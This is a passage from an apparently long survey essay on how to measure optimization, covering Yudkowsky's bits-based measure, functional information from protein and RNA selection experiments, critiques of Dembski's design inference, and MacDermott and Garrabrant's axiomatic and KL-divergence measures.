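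Altair expects these tools to help with borderline cases such as the bottle cap. A commenter on the draft replied with another reason that a bottle cap is not an optimizer: it stops keeping the water in when its surroundings change. This is a test of robustness, the basis of Alex Flint's rival account, whereas Yudkowsky's number measures only improbability.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* observes that a ranking can't be averaged over time, so one has to pick a moment at which to score the trajectory, and no moment is obviously right. Altair proposes scoring only the later state, because how good the earlier ones were no longer matters. If someone cares that a thing once happened, their memory of it is part of the later state and can count there.

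### Forgetting the optimizer

The baseline is supposed to describe what would happen without the optimizer. Abram Demski argues in *Meaning and Agency* (2023) that this is harder to construct than it looks. In the airport example, the passenger is uncertain about every turn but still expects to arrive on time, so measured against the passenger's beliefs, arriving scores about 0 bits. The natural baseline, a car that turns at random, would give a high score, but constructing it requires forgetting that the driver is competent while keeping every other belief about the city and the car. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector" to identify what to forget. The measure could then only check optimizers that someone had already found.

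One commenter answered that people do this kind of forgetting all the time. For example, they judge how capable a friend is by imagining a typical person in the friend's place and comparing the results. Sometimes they don't need to forget anything because they already have a baseline. Someone who climbs a hill expecting forest and sees a grid of suburban houses finds the view very improbable given what they expected. Demski agreed that people can often do this but doubted that a satisfying mathematical version exists.

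Demski's alternative, called endorsement, uses Alice's honest beliefs instead of an artificial baseline. Alice counts Bob as an agent pursuing a goal if, on learning what Bob chose, she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. The driver passes this test because the passenger, on learning that the driver would turn left, would also choose left. But the test can miss weak optimizers. A strong chess player wouldn't endorse a beginner's moves, although the beginner is plainly trying to win, and a commenter objected that children are agents even though adults do everything better. Demski replied that one can judge them from the standpoint of someone with less time or less data, but choosing a suitably limited standpoint looks a lot like choosing a baseline.

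Yudkowsky also noticed that people tend to take their own abilities as the baseline, so they give no credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. In 2008 he offered this as one reason why people said AI had made no progress.

Demski's objection matters little for a tidying robot, because anyone can unplug it and see what the room looks like without it. It matters more in the case alignment theorists find hard, a trained network that may or may not contain an inner optimizer, because nobody knows what to remove to make the same comparison.

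### What full knowledge does to the score

Garrett Baker worried that nothing would count as an optimizer to someone who knew everything. A reply in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example in which more knowledge can make a robot that tidies a room look like a stronger optimizer. The robot's owner gives the room a 1/2048 probability of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits. If the owner learns more and lowers the probability to 1/4096, the score rises to 12 bits.

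Baker still thought that defining optimization by surprise was too indirect, like defining an atom as whatever makes the hypothesis "there is an atom here" predict well, which nobody would do. Altair answered that optimization is defined as the state moving up an ordering, and that the number of bits only measures it, roughly as length measures an object. Another commenter pointed out that the baseline seems to depend on someone's beliefs, while an object's length doesn't.

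The best response in the exchange was to replace beliefs with a controlled experiment that records what happens to a messy room with the robot in it, and then to the same room without the robot. This removes the observer's opinions. But if the world is deterministic and the two rooms are otherwise exactly alike, the room without the robot either ends up tidy or doesn't, so the baseline probability of "tidy" is 1 or 0 and the score is 0 bits or infinity. A score like 11 bits requires many rooms that differ in their details, and somebody has to decide which rooms to include. The number of bits therefore depends on the chosen range of cases, though full knowledge doesn't make optimization vanish.

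### Easy results with high scores

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that Yudkowsky's measure depends only on the result, and thinks a measure of optimization should reflect how hard the result is to achieve. Suppose one button brings about the best possible world and another produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but Yudkowsky's measure gives pressing the first a vastly higher score.

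A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must form a music file with a nice song in it. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less, even though this task takes talent and a few lines of code solve the first. Great effort can also earn a low score. An AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads can earn about 1 bit at most, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds structures around a star to make sure the coin is gone.

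Yudkowsky replied to the song example that alternating bits seem easy because people immediately see the short program that produces them. For a mind that could only try strings and be told "right" or "wrong", they would be the harder task. He thinks impressiveness is a complicated notion that should be built out of optimization power, and that intelligence is different from both because it has to be efficient and work across many domains. Altair replies to the button objection that optimization belongs to the whole system, including the buttons. We can separate one part from its environment, and then ask how it would do elsewhere, only if that part is responsible for the optimization.

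The score here also depends on the baseline. Compared with someone who presses one of the two buttons at random, the best possible world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. The rest of the enormous score is due to whoever built a machine that can produce that world. Yudkowsky also allows for scoring plans instead of outcomes, by how rare it is for a plan to have such high expected utility. That would bring the score closer to the presser's contribution, but it requires a utility function.

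The two-button example seems decisive against using the number to measure skill, but it is a weaker objection to using the number to explain what "optimized for X" means. A key fits its lock equally well whether the locksmith took a minute or a week to cut it, and people who call the key optimized for the lock aren't judging the locksmith's skill.

### Rankings chosen afterwards

Yudkowsky requires that a target shorten the description of what happened, which rules out rankings chosen to fit the outcome. In *Draft: Detecting optimization*, Altair uses Bayes' theorem to reach much the same conclusion, with the example of a coin that lands heads 20 times in a row.

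A fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and a coin that always lands heads does so with certainty. If one coin in a thousand always lands heads, then after 20 heads the odds are about a thousand to one that this coin is one of them. A coin rigged to produce a particular jumbled sequence of 20 flips would also explain that sequence perfectly. But there are 2²⁰ possible sequences, and if the one-in-a-thousand chance of rigging is spread evenly over all of them, the low prior probability of that particular rigging exactly cancels its better fit. The odds stay at a thousand to one that the coin is fair. Similarly, Altair argues that an optimizer could have aimed at exactly the state the world reached, but the prior probability of such an optimizer is tiny.

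This needs a rule for which targets are likely beforehand. Altair uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, and gives high priors to targets with short programs. Altair also gives a physical reason to expect simple targets. An optimizer that stores its ordering inside itself is only part of the system, so the ordering has to be much smaller than a full description of the system's state. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* (Dingle and Hutter, 2026) also gives some support, arguing that the best and worst solutions to an optimization problem are, under certain circumstances, more likely than others to have low complexity.

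But Altair also hopes to detect optimization from the low complexity of the state itself, which is a weaker test. A state can be simple without being optimal for anything, even if optimal states tend to be simple. A salt crystal, for example, has a very short description, but few people would say it looks optimized. No general method exists for calculating Kolmogorov complexity either, so in practice one has to rely on whatever patterns one can find.

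A high score also doesn't show by itself that an optimizer was at work. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that the score uses the probability of doing at least this well without an optimizer, but leaves out how likely the result would be with one. If every optimizer that might be present would score at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that none was there. Bayes' theorem uses both probabilities, so inferring an optimizer from a result also requires some idea of what optimizers can do.

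## A function and a threshold for finished objects (functional information)

Someone who digs up an old key has no record of the blank it came from and never saw anybody cut it. A measure for this case can use only the object and a description of what it does. The biologist Jack Szostak proposed one in 2003, and Hazen and colleagues developed it in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). They call it functional information:

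I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

Here E is a degree of function, such as how strongly a molecule binds its target, and F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the function at least that well. This is Yudkowsky's formula with configurations ranked by their performance on a measurable task and treated as equally likely. The set of possible configurations replaces what would have happened without optimization.

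The optimization target X is then a pair of a function, with the signature configuration → number, and a threshold on that number. Measuring the result in bits also requires a space of configurations. For the house key, the space is every possible pattern of cuts, and a threshold of opening the lock at all gives the worn key's 12 bits. For the marble, the function is lowness, the threshold is the bottom row, and the space is the 16 slots, which again gives 2 bits.

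Functional information is 0 bits when every configuration meets the threshold, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of configurations, when only one does. If no configuration performs the function, the value is undefined. For example, no pattern of cuts on a house key will start a car, so the functional information of house keys for starting cars is undefined, however intricate their notches.

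### Counting what works

Hazen and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten-letter messages that tell a fire department about a fire on Main Street. FIREONMAIN would work, and so might some misspellings. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible strings would bring a quick response, which gives about 37 bits (they print 36). An exact figure requires the degree of function of every possible configuration, and nobody has tested how fire departments respond to garbled messages.

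A large random sample can replace the full list. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made 6 × 10¹² proteins, each a chain of 80 random amino acids, and looked for any that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They attached each protein to the RNA that encodes it, so they could copy and read those that bound ATP. They passed the library over a column carrying ATP, kept what stuck, copied it and repeated this (Brem 2001, *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*). After eight rounds, 6.2% of the library bound the column. The selection yielded four new ATP-binding proteins, unrelated to one another or to any known protein.

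They estimated that about one random protein in 10¹¹ binds ATP, which corresponds to 36.5 bits. Szostak later gave ASBMB Today the same figure. Dividing the four proteins recovered by the 6 × 10¹² screened gives a lower frequency, about one in 1.5 × 10¹², or 40.4 bits, but a selection can lose working proteins, so the number recovered is a minimum. Both figures are far below the roughly 346 bits needed to specify one exact chain of 80 amino acids. At one in 10¹¹, about 10⁹³ different chains of that length would bind ATP.

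Brem points out that the proteins from the first eight rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to help them bind, so proteins that bind without RNA may be rarer than one in 10¹¹. Brem also reports the estimate as covering any given biological activity, but the experiment tested only ATP binding. The 36.5 bits apply to the binding threshold for the column used in the first phase. The best protein came later, after the researchers had introduced mutations and selected again, and they did not measure how rare proteins that good are.

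*Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures* (Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues, 2004) bears on how quickly the bits rise with the threshold. It compares eleven RNAs that bind GTP, a close relative of ATP. The RNAs came from a library of 5 × 10¹⁴ sequences, half of them fully random and half built around a short, stable hairpin (Carothers and Szostak, 2006, *In Vitro Selection of Functional Oligonucleotides and the Origins of Biochemical Activity*). The weakest binder needed a GTP concentration of about 8 micromolar to fill half its binding sites, and the tightest needed 9 nanomolar, nearly 900 times less.

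For each RNA, the team selected variants that still worked to find out which positions could change. A position that must hold one particular base out of four contributes 2 bits, a position where either of two bases works equally well contributes 1 bit, and a position where any base works contributes 0. Structures that bound ten times as tightly needed about 10 more bits, equivalent to fixing five more positions, and were about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences. Across the eleven RNAs' full range of binding strengths, that trend implies a difference of roughly 30 bits.

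These numbers measure the rarity of a single structure, whereas functional information is based on all the structures that meet the threshold. If 1,000 unrelated structures of 45 bits each bound GTP equally well, the functional information would be about 35 bits. Carothers and Szostak think that many such alternatives exist, because several of the eleven RNAs are so complex that any particular one was very unlikely to be in the library. The measured bits are therefore better read as an upper limit on the functional information.

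*Solution structure of an informationally complex high-affinity RNA aptamer to GTP*, by Carothers, Davis and colleagues, describes the shape of an RNA that binds GTP tightly and takes about 45 bits to specify. It compares this RNA with a weaker one that binds ATP and takes about 35 bits. The two hold their targets in much the same way. Unexpectedly, most of the extra bits go to bonds within the GTP-binding RNA that keep it in the right shape, so someone who examined only the parts that touch GTP would miss much of what makes the molecule good at binding it.

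The tighter binders were also no more selective about what they bound. "Binds ATP" and "binds ATP but not its relative AMP" are different functions and can have different solutions. Several laboratories that selected RNAs for binding ATP repeatedly found the same structure. When researchers also required the RNAs to distinguish ATP from AMP, they found a new structure, which apparently takes more information to specify.

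Software lets researchers measure every sampled configuration exactly. Hazen and colleagues generated 10 million random programs, each 300 instructions long, in Avida, a platform for artificial life, and counted how often each program performed a particular logical operation. Functional information rose unevenly with the threshold. For example, it jumped between 48 and 49 executions each time they repeated the experiment. They attribute this to distinct families of solutions, each with its own maximum number of executions, so raising the threshold past that maximum removes a whole family at once. Near such a point, a small change in the threshold can change the score a lot.

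A random sample of N objects can't reveal a fraction much smaller than 1/N. Sampling from Keefe and Szostak's library could therefore detect functions of up to about 42 bits, or 53 bits with the largest RNA libraries, which have about 10¹⁶ sequences. Sampling can't be used for Paley's favorite example, the eye, because nobody can build a random library of eyes. An eye's functional information is well defined only after someone has chosen a space of possible organs, and even then no known method would measure it.

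### Being good at X and being optimized for X

Functional information doesn't depend on how an object came about, so it can't distinguish a thing made for X from one that happens to do X well. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin illustrated the difference in 1979 with St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Its domes rest on round arches, and where two arches meet at a corner they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. Putting a dome on round arches inevitably creates these spaces, and the artists decorated them with mosaics. The mosaics fit so neatly that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them. Gould and Lewontin argued that many biologists make the same mistake when they explain each useful trait as an adaptation without asking whether it is a by-product of something else.

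Daniel Dennett later objected that the builders could have filled the corners in other ways and may have chosen these smooth surfaces because they suited mosaics. Whether he is right is a question about history, and the answer would not change the result in bits from counting all the corner shapes that would display a mosaic at least as well as these do.

Larry Wright's account of function uses history, since it requires that a thing be there because of what it does. River beds seem to meet this requirement, and so does a leak in an example from Christopher Boorse. A laboratory hose leaks gas, which knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The leak persists because it releases gas, so releasing gas is its function on Wright's definition.

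Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory excludes such cases by requiring copying. Hearts have the "proper function" of pumping because the pumping of earlier hearts helps explain why animals with hearts left descendants with hearts. The leak in the hose wasn't copied from earlier leaks because of their effects, and river beds don't have ancestors in this sense either. A newly invented tool has no ancestors, but it can get a function indirectly, from its maker's intentions.

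Under this theory, a perfect duplicate of a human heart produced by a chance collision of atoms would pump blood but have no proper function. That seems wrong to many people as an account of what hearts are for, but it seems right as an account of "optimized for". The duplicate would look optimized for pumping even though nothing had optimized it.

Robert Cummins's account gives the duplicate a function as soon as a surgeon connects it to a body, because its pumping then helps explain how the body moves oxygen around. On this view, functions are relative to the capacity we want to explain. A heart's pumping contributes to circulation, and its sound helps doctors diagnose disease. By the same reasoning, a glasses wearer's nose has the function of holding up glasses.

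Each account would add something different to the type of X. Millikan's adds a lineage, which consists of earlier versions of the thing, how well they performed, and the claim that they were copied because they performed well. With a lineage, a stopped heart can still be for pumping, although its measured performance is zero. Cummins's account adds a containing system and one of that system's capacities. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, because the system determines how much is enough. For example, an adult's body at rest needs a heart that pumps about five liters a minute.

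Functional information is closer to Cummins's account of function, since both depend only on what a thing can do now. Ordinary talk of optimization is closer to Millikan's account, because it also depends on how the thing came about. If people learn that a landslide broke a rock into the shape of an arrowhead, they stop saying the rock was optimized for piercing, even though it may pierce as well as before.

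### Improbable under which process

William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, tried to infer an object's origin from a similar calculation. He said something has "specified complexity" if it fits a pattern with a short description and is very unlikely to arise by chance. A royal flush in poker is a small example. It is easy to describe, it turns up about once in 650,000 deals (19 bits), and people suspect cheating when a player keeps getting one. Dembski set the threshold for specified complexity at about 500 bits, argued that no unguided process can produce it, and concluded that living things show signs of design.

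The problem is what he counts as chance. Imagine a lock that takes a key with 170 cuts, each at one of eight depths, and opens for only one pattern. That pattern has 510 bits of functional information, and nobody would find it by guessing whole patterns at random. Suppose the lock also turns a little further for each correct cut. A machine could then try all eight depths for the first cut, keep the one that turns the lock furthest, and go on to the next. It would have the right key after at most 8 × 170 = 1,360 trials, without knowing the pattern in advance. The key has 510 bits in both cases, but the probability of finding it is 2⁻⁵¹⁰ for a single random guess and 1 for the machine.

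Natural selection is less orderly than this machine, but it also keeps partial improvements. To infer design, Dembski would have to show that an organ is improbable under every relevant process, including selection acting on earlier and simpler versions. He can't show this from the fraction of arrangements that work.

Dembski replies with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no search method does better than blind guessing when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to configurations. The machine would indeed be useless if the lock gave no sign of progress until all 170 cuts were correct. Dembski infers that evolution can succeed only if something has already supplied a helpful assignment of scores. But in almost all of the assignments in that average, a configuration's score has nothing to do with the scores of its neighbors. Ordinary chemistry supplies a more helpful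 assignment, because changing one unit of a protein often leaves it working slightly better or worse than before.

Experiments support this for some functions. Mutation and further selection raised the share of ATP binders in Keefe and Szostak's library from 6.2% to 34%. Carothers and Szostak describe how researchers turned an RNA that joins two pieces of RNA into one that copies up to 14 bases from a template, in several steps. But a library built around an RNA that already bound ATP was no better than a random one as a source of RNAs that use ATP in a reaction. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a path of small improvements leads to a given function, and they can't do so by counting all the configurations that work.

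Hazen and colleagues write that functional information quantifies the probability that a configuration with a given degree of function will emerge. This can cause some of the same confusion, because it is true only of one configuration drawn at random. Keefe and Szostak drew 6 × 10¹² configurations, so if one in 10¹¹ binds ATP, they could expect about 60 binders without any selection for better ones.

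If an object has 510 bits of functional information for a function that someone named beforehand, it almost certainly didn't come from a single random draw. It could have come from selection, a designer, or sometimes ordinary physics. For example, ordinary physics produces salt crystals, even though regular lattices are a tiny fraction of the ways their atoms could be arranged.

### A law of increasing functional information

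*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong et al., 2023) proposes a law of nature that a system's functional information increases if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. Established laws involve quantities such as mass, energy or force, and the paper suggests functional information as the corresponding quantity for systems that evolve. The law is meant to cover minerals and stars as well as organisms, so a "function" can be as general as being more stable than the alternatives.

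On one reading, the law is close to a truism. If selection for a function means that configurations which perform it better outlast or outnumber the others, then average performance will tend to rise, and functional information with it. The law says more than this only if the function is fixed in advance. Fish that settle in dark caves lose their sight over many generations, so their functional information for seeing goes down. A defender of the law can answer that selection in caves favors saving the energy that eyes use. That may be true, but if the function can be chosen after the result is known, the law has the same problem as the claim that a sand pile is optimized for having every grain where it is.

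The law is also hard to test. A test requires knowing what fraction of configurations perform the function at least as well as the observed one, and nobody can list all the configurations of a mineral or a living cell, let alone measure them. Selected RNAs and Avida programs are easier to study, but in both cases the experimenters chose the function.

When there is no experimenter to choose the function, patterns in sand can be scored in different ways. In 2007 Hazen and colleagues suggested scoring sand ripples by how much energy they dissipate from the water flowing over them. Wong and colleagues score dunes by how strong a disturbance it takes to destroy them. A pattern that dissipates a lot of energy might be easy to destroy, and nothing about the sand determines which of the two functions to use.

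## A utility function with a baseline (MacDermott and Garrabrant)

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, and a threshold shows only whether an outcome passed it. But getting the second best of three outcomes seems a bigger achievement if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and a co-author looked for a measure that reflects this. They hoped to derive it from utility functions, much as Shannon derived information from probabilities.

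The optimization target X is now a utility function u, with the signature outcome → number. The measure takes u, the baseline distribution p, and the distribution q that the optimizer produces, and returns a number. E_p[u] is the average utility under p. If the bottom row of the box has utility 1 and every other slot has utility 0, then E_p[u] is ¼ for the untouched marble and E_q[u] is 1 for the shaken one. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary here, since any two values that rank the bottom row higher give an equivalent utility function. The sizes of the gaps between utility levels matter only when there are at least three levels.

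### Two early attempts

Yudkowsky's measure uses the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the actual outcome x. MacDermott and the co-author tried replacing that probability with a share of the baseline's expected utility, counted from the worst outcome w:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over outcomes y at least as good as x / Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all y ]

Rescaling or shifting u doesn't change this number. But the shaken marble scores 0 bits, because the bottom row supplies all of the baseline's utility above the worst, which makes the fraction 1. The measure also fails in the three-outcome case that motivated it. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the second best scores 0 however good it is.

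The score also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Adding a seventeenth slot to the box, with baseline probability 0 and a utility of −99, raises the shaken marble's score from 0 to 1.99 bits. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the score rises toward Yudkowsky's number, because the differences among the possible outcomes become negligible next to their distance from the worst outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* says the opposite, that a terrible impossible outcome makes the score arbitrarily low. The sensitivity is a serious fault in either direction. One commenter suggested measuring utility relative to the default result instead, but then gains and losses cancel in the denominator, which causes a division by zero.

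Altair had met a related problem in 2012. In *mathematical measures of optimization power*, Altair considered how expected utility changes from moment to moment, and wanted a measure with the same sign as that change. Altair also wanted constant optimization to make expected utility grow exponentially, because optimizers can use their gains to make further gains. The rate of change alone would give only steady growth. Dividing it by expected utility gives exponential growth, but the wrong sign when expected utility is negative, so Altair tentatively divided by the absolute value:

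OP = (rate of change of E[u]) / |E[u]|

If expected utility is 10 and rises by 1 per hour, dividing the rate by the utility gives 0.1 per hour. Adding 90 to every utility changes no preferences but lowers the result to 0.01 per hour. Altair wondered whether utility might have a natural zero at the point where an optimizer has no resources to act with. A commenter disagreed, arguing that when people assign negative utility to stubbing a toe, they mean a change from what would otherwise have happened, which doesn't fix a zero for the whole scale. Another commenter suggested dividing by the standard deviation of expected utility across the agent's options, which removes the dependence on the zero point. A later forum post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, called Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive.

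### The requirements

In August 2023 MacDermott and the co-author tried the opposite approach, setting out what they wanted from a measure before looking for a formula. *Optimisation Measures* lists six formal requirements on OP(p, q, u), which should hold for every baseline p, all achieved distributions q and r, and every utility function u:

1. Continuity: a small enough change in p, q or u changes the score as little as one likes.
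2. Invariance to rescaling: OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for every α > 0.
3. Invariance to shifting: OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) for every number β.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: OP(p, q, u) = 0 whenever E_q[u] = E_p[u].
5. Strict monotonicity: OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) whenever E_q[u] > E_r[u].
6. Linearity in mixtures: OP(p, λq + (1−λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1−λ)OP(p, r, u) for every λ from 0 to 1.

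Together, requirements 4 and 5 make the score positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. Linearity comes from an analogy with Shannon entropy, which is the average information content of a random variable's outcomes. A process's score should likewise be the average of its possible outcomes' scores.

One has to exclude utility functions that give every outcome the same value. Otherwise one could shrink any u toward a constant function without changing its score, and continuity would force every score to be 0.

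MacDermott and Garrabrant added an informal seventh requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". A measure is weird if it changes when someone invents an impossible outcome. An interesting measure should offer insights that would be much harder to reach by thinking about utility functions directly.

Yudkowsky's measure meets the two invariance requirements and linearity but fails the other three. It fails monotonicity, for example, when three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that makes the middle outcome certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores −log₂(2/3) = 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the best and the worst has an expected utility of 2 but scores ½ × log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits. No measure based on the ranking of outcomes alone could avoid such cases, since that ranking doesn't determine which of two gambles is better.

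Continuity fails because of ties. As the middle outcome's utility rises from 3 toward 4, the best outcome's score stays at 1.58 bits, but when the two utilities become equal, it drops to 0.58 bits. Someone who thinks X is only a ranking can accept these failures, since the requirements are based on the assumption that the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter.

### What the requirements leave open

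A measure satisfies all six requirements exactly when it has the form

OP(p, q, u) = c · (E_q[u] − E_p[u])

Here c is a positive number that may depend on p and u but not on q. It must vary continuously, halve when all utilities double, and stay the same when a constant is added to them all. Equivalently, one picks a single normalized version v of the utility function, shifted so that E_p[v] = 0, and reports the expected value of v under q.

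The proof begins with linearity. Any distribution is a mixture of certainties, so its score must be the average of the scores its outcomes would get if they were certain. If f(x) is the score for making x certain, then

OP(p, q, u) = Σ q(x) f(x) = E_q[f]

This makes f a function from outcomes to numbers, like a utility function. By strict monotonicity, f ranks all gambles in the same order as u, and a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern implies that two such functions can differ only in scale and zero point, so f = c·u + b for some positive c. Take the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. Under u, the middle one is exactly as good as a gamble with a ¾ chance of the best and a ¼ chance of the worst. f must also rank the two equally, so its values for the best and worst outcomes determine its value for the middle one.

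By requirement 4, leaving the baseline unchanged must score 0, so b = −c·E_p[u], which gives the formula. The conditions on c come from continuity and the two invariance requirements, and it is easy to check that any c meeting them yields a measure that satisfies all six requirements.

Several natural choices of c are available. One is to divide the gain in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst outcomes, which gives the shaken marble a score of 0.75. Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had suggested dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which gives 1.73, or by the largest gain possible, which gives 1. All three satisfy the requirements if every outcome has some baseline probability. (*Optimisation Measures* divides by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, but this reverses the sign for anyone who prefers them the other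 way round.)

MacDermott and Garrabrant had hoped for a quantity as different from utility as information is from probability, but they got expected utility in other units. They read the theorem as moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven requirements. The theorem doesn't strictly prove this, because c could depend on p and u in a subtle way that turns out to be illuminating, and nobody has defined "interesting" precisely enough to rule that out.

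But when two actions share a baseline and a utility function, c cancels out of the ratio of their scores, so any new insight would have to come from comparing different baselines or different goals. A commenter on the earlier post doubted that comparing different goals makes sense, and imagined two identical agents, except that one has an easy goal and the other an impossible one. They might deserve equal scores because they are equally able, or the successful one might deserve a higher score. The reply was that the agent with the easy goal probably has more optimization power, and that unfair comparisons between goals are no reason to give up on measuring progress toward a single goal.

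Axioms can produce a logarithm if they connect utility to probability from the start. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) assumes that a system produces an outcome with higher probability exactly when the outcome is more desirable. Because its three axioms build in this assumption, they allow only one conversion between utility and information. MacDermott's requirements include no comparable assumption.

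MacDermott and the co-author also gave reasons their whole approach might be misguided. Utility functions might already be the True Name of optimization, since they measure it directly, whereas a probability is not a measure of information. Altair might be right that orderings are the proper starting point. Or the analogy with Shannon might copy the form of his work without its substance, in which case a clear practical use would be a better guide than a list of axioms.

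### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping linearity. His proposal starts with a measure of disturbance, meaning how much an action changes the world, for better or worse. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would produce a result at least as good as the actual one. *Optimisation Measures* uses KL divergence for this:

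OP⁺(p, q, u) = the minimum of KL(p‖p′) over all p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_q[u]

In the example with outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the baseline has an expected utility of 7/3. An action that makes the middle outcome certain raises this to 3, but it drastically changes the probabilities by ruling out the other two outcomes. Lowering the worst outcome's probability from 1/3 to 1/6 and raising the best outcome's from 1/3 to 1/2 also gives an expected utility of 3, with a divergence from the baseline of only 0.14 bits. No smaller divergence is enough to reach 3, so the action's score is 0.14 bits, even though the action changed the probabilities more than it needed to.

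The formula gives 0 to any action that lowers expected utility. For those actions, MacDermott and Garrabrant subtract the size of the smallest change to q that would make the result as good as the baseline. The even gamble between the best and worst outcomes needs only a small change, to a 7/12 chance of the best, and scores −0.02 bits. The combined measure therefore ranks the two actions correctly, unlike Yudkowsky's. It meets every formal requirement except linearity, and they called it interesting and "not obviously weird".

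The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. For the shaken marble, p′ must put all its probability in the bottom row, since no other distribution has an expected utility of 1, and KL(p‖p′) is then infinite. The p′ that minimizes KL(p′‖p) instead spreads its probability evenly over the bottom row, which gives a divergence of 2 bits. A machine that always leaves the marble in slot 1 also scores 2, as it does under Yudkowsky's measure. The table below gives scores in bits for machines that get the marble into the bottom row with different probabilities.

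| Chance of bottom row | Posted order, KL(p‖p′) | Reverse order, KL(p′‖p) | Yudkowsky's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (untouched) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.72 | 1.37 | 1.80 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 1.90 | 1.98 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Sanov's theorem in probability theory gives the reverse order a concrete interpretation. Suppose there are many untouched boxes. The chance that at least half of their marbles lie in the bottom row roughly halves for every five boxes added. This rate, 0.21 bits per box, is the score in the table. The reverse-order measure therefore generalizes Yudkowsky's idea of improbability from single outcomes to average results.

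The posted order is also weird by MacDermott's own standard. Suppose we add a jackpot slot that is worth 1,000 but impossible under the baseline. The formula allows p′ to move probability to such outcomes, and a 0.075% chance of the jackpot is enough to raise expected utility to 1, so the shaken marble's score falls from infinity to about 0.001 bits. In the reverse order, moving probability to an impossible outcome takes infinitely many bits, so the score stays at 2. But if the jackpot has a baseline probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 0, even the reverse order gives less than 0.07 bits. This seems to follow from taking expected utility seriously, since anyone who values a jackpot that highly should regard a marble in the bottom row as a minor gain.

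Other fields had already used the reverse order for similar purposes. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, model a decision-maker with limited resources by trading utility against the KL divergence from a default policy. In machine learning, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) studies training steps that maximize expected reward minus a penalty proportional to KL(π‖μ), where μ is the model's behavior before the step and π its behavior after. The solution to such problems has a standard form, which also gives the smallest disturbance in Garrabrant's problem when the order is reversed:

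p′(x) = p(x)·e^(k·u(x)) / Σ p(y)·e^(k·u(y))

Each outcome's probability grows or shrinks according to its utility, and we raise k until the expected utility is high enough. Outcomes of equal utility keep their relative probabilities, so the probability spreads evenly over the bottom row.

Without linearity, one can't generally find the score of a mixture by averaging the scores of its parts. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to shake the box. The marble then has a 5/8 chance of ending in the bottom row, and the reverse-order score is 0.45 bits, not the average of 0 and 2. One can still score a single outcome by treating it as certain, but one can't average such scores to find the score of the process that produced it. *Optimisation Measures* compares this to having entropy without information. This is awkward for judging a finished key, because one has only a single outcome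 and no record of what else the locksmith might have made.

### Difficulty and desirability

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* questioned the requirements that tie the score to expected utility. For example, someone who wants to maximize income might be able to either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, even though the robbery is surely harder to succeed at.

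According to the reply, one might reasonably want to measure difficulty, but there is also an intuition that only useful optimization deserves credit. A robbery that the robber neither enjoys nor profits from much isn't impressive in that sense. An afterthought in the reply was that a desirable result suggests more strongly than a difficult one that a person had many options to choose from, because people don't usually aim for difficulty. MacDermott and the co-author were open to dropping requirements 4 and 5, but thought this would need an argument about what the measure is for.

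The requirements seem right for the phrase "optimized for X". The robbery may be highly optimized for escaping the police, but that is a different X. Garrabrant's proposal also partly separates the two intuitions, because a successful robbery may disturb the baseline a great deal while the smallest disturbance that would earn the same money is slight. But even the total disturbance measures improbability, not effort. *What is optimization power, formally?* notes that informal talk of optimization power is often about speed and computing capacity, and suggests looking for a definition in computational complexity theory, which the proposals it surveys don't use.

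### Optimization in several steps

MacDermott and the co-author thought sequences of optimization were the most promising direction for further work. Shannon required the information in two independent events to be the sum of the information in each. For optimization, one could require that if a process moves the world from p₁ to p₂ and then to p₃, the scores for the two steps add up to the score for the whole change:

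OP(p₁, p₃, u) = OP(p₁, p₂, u) + OP(p₂, p₃, u)

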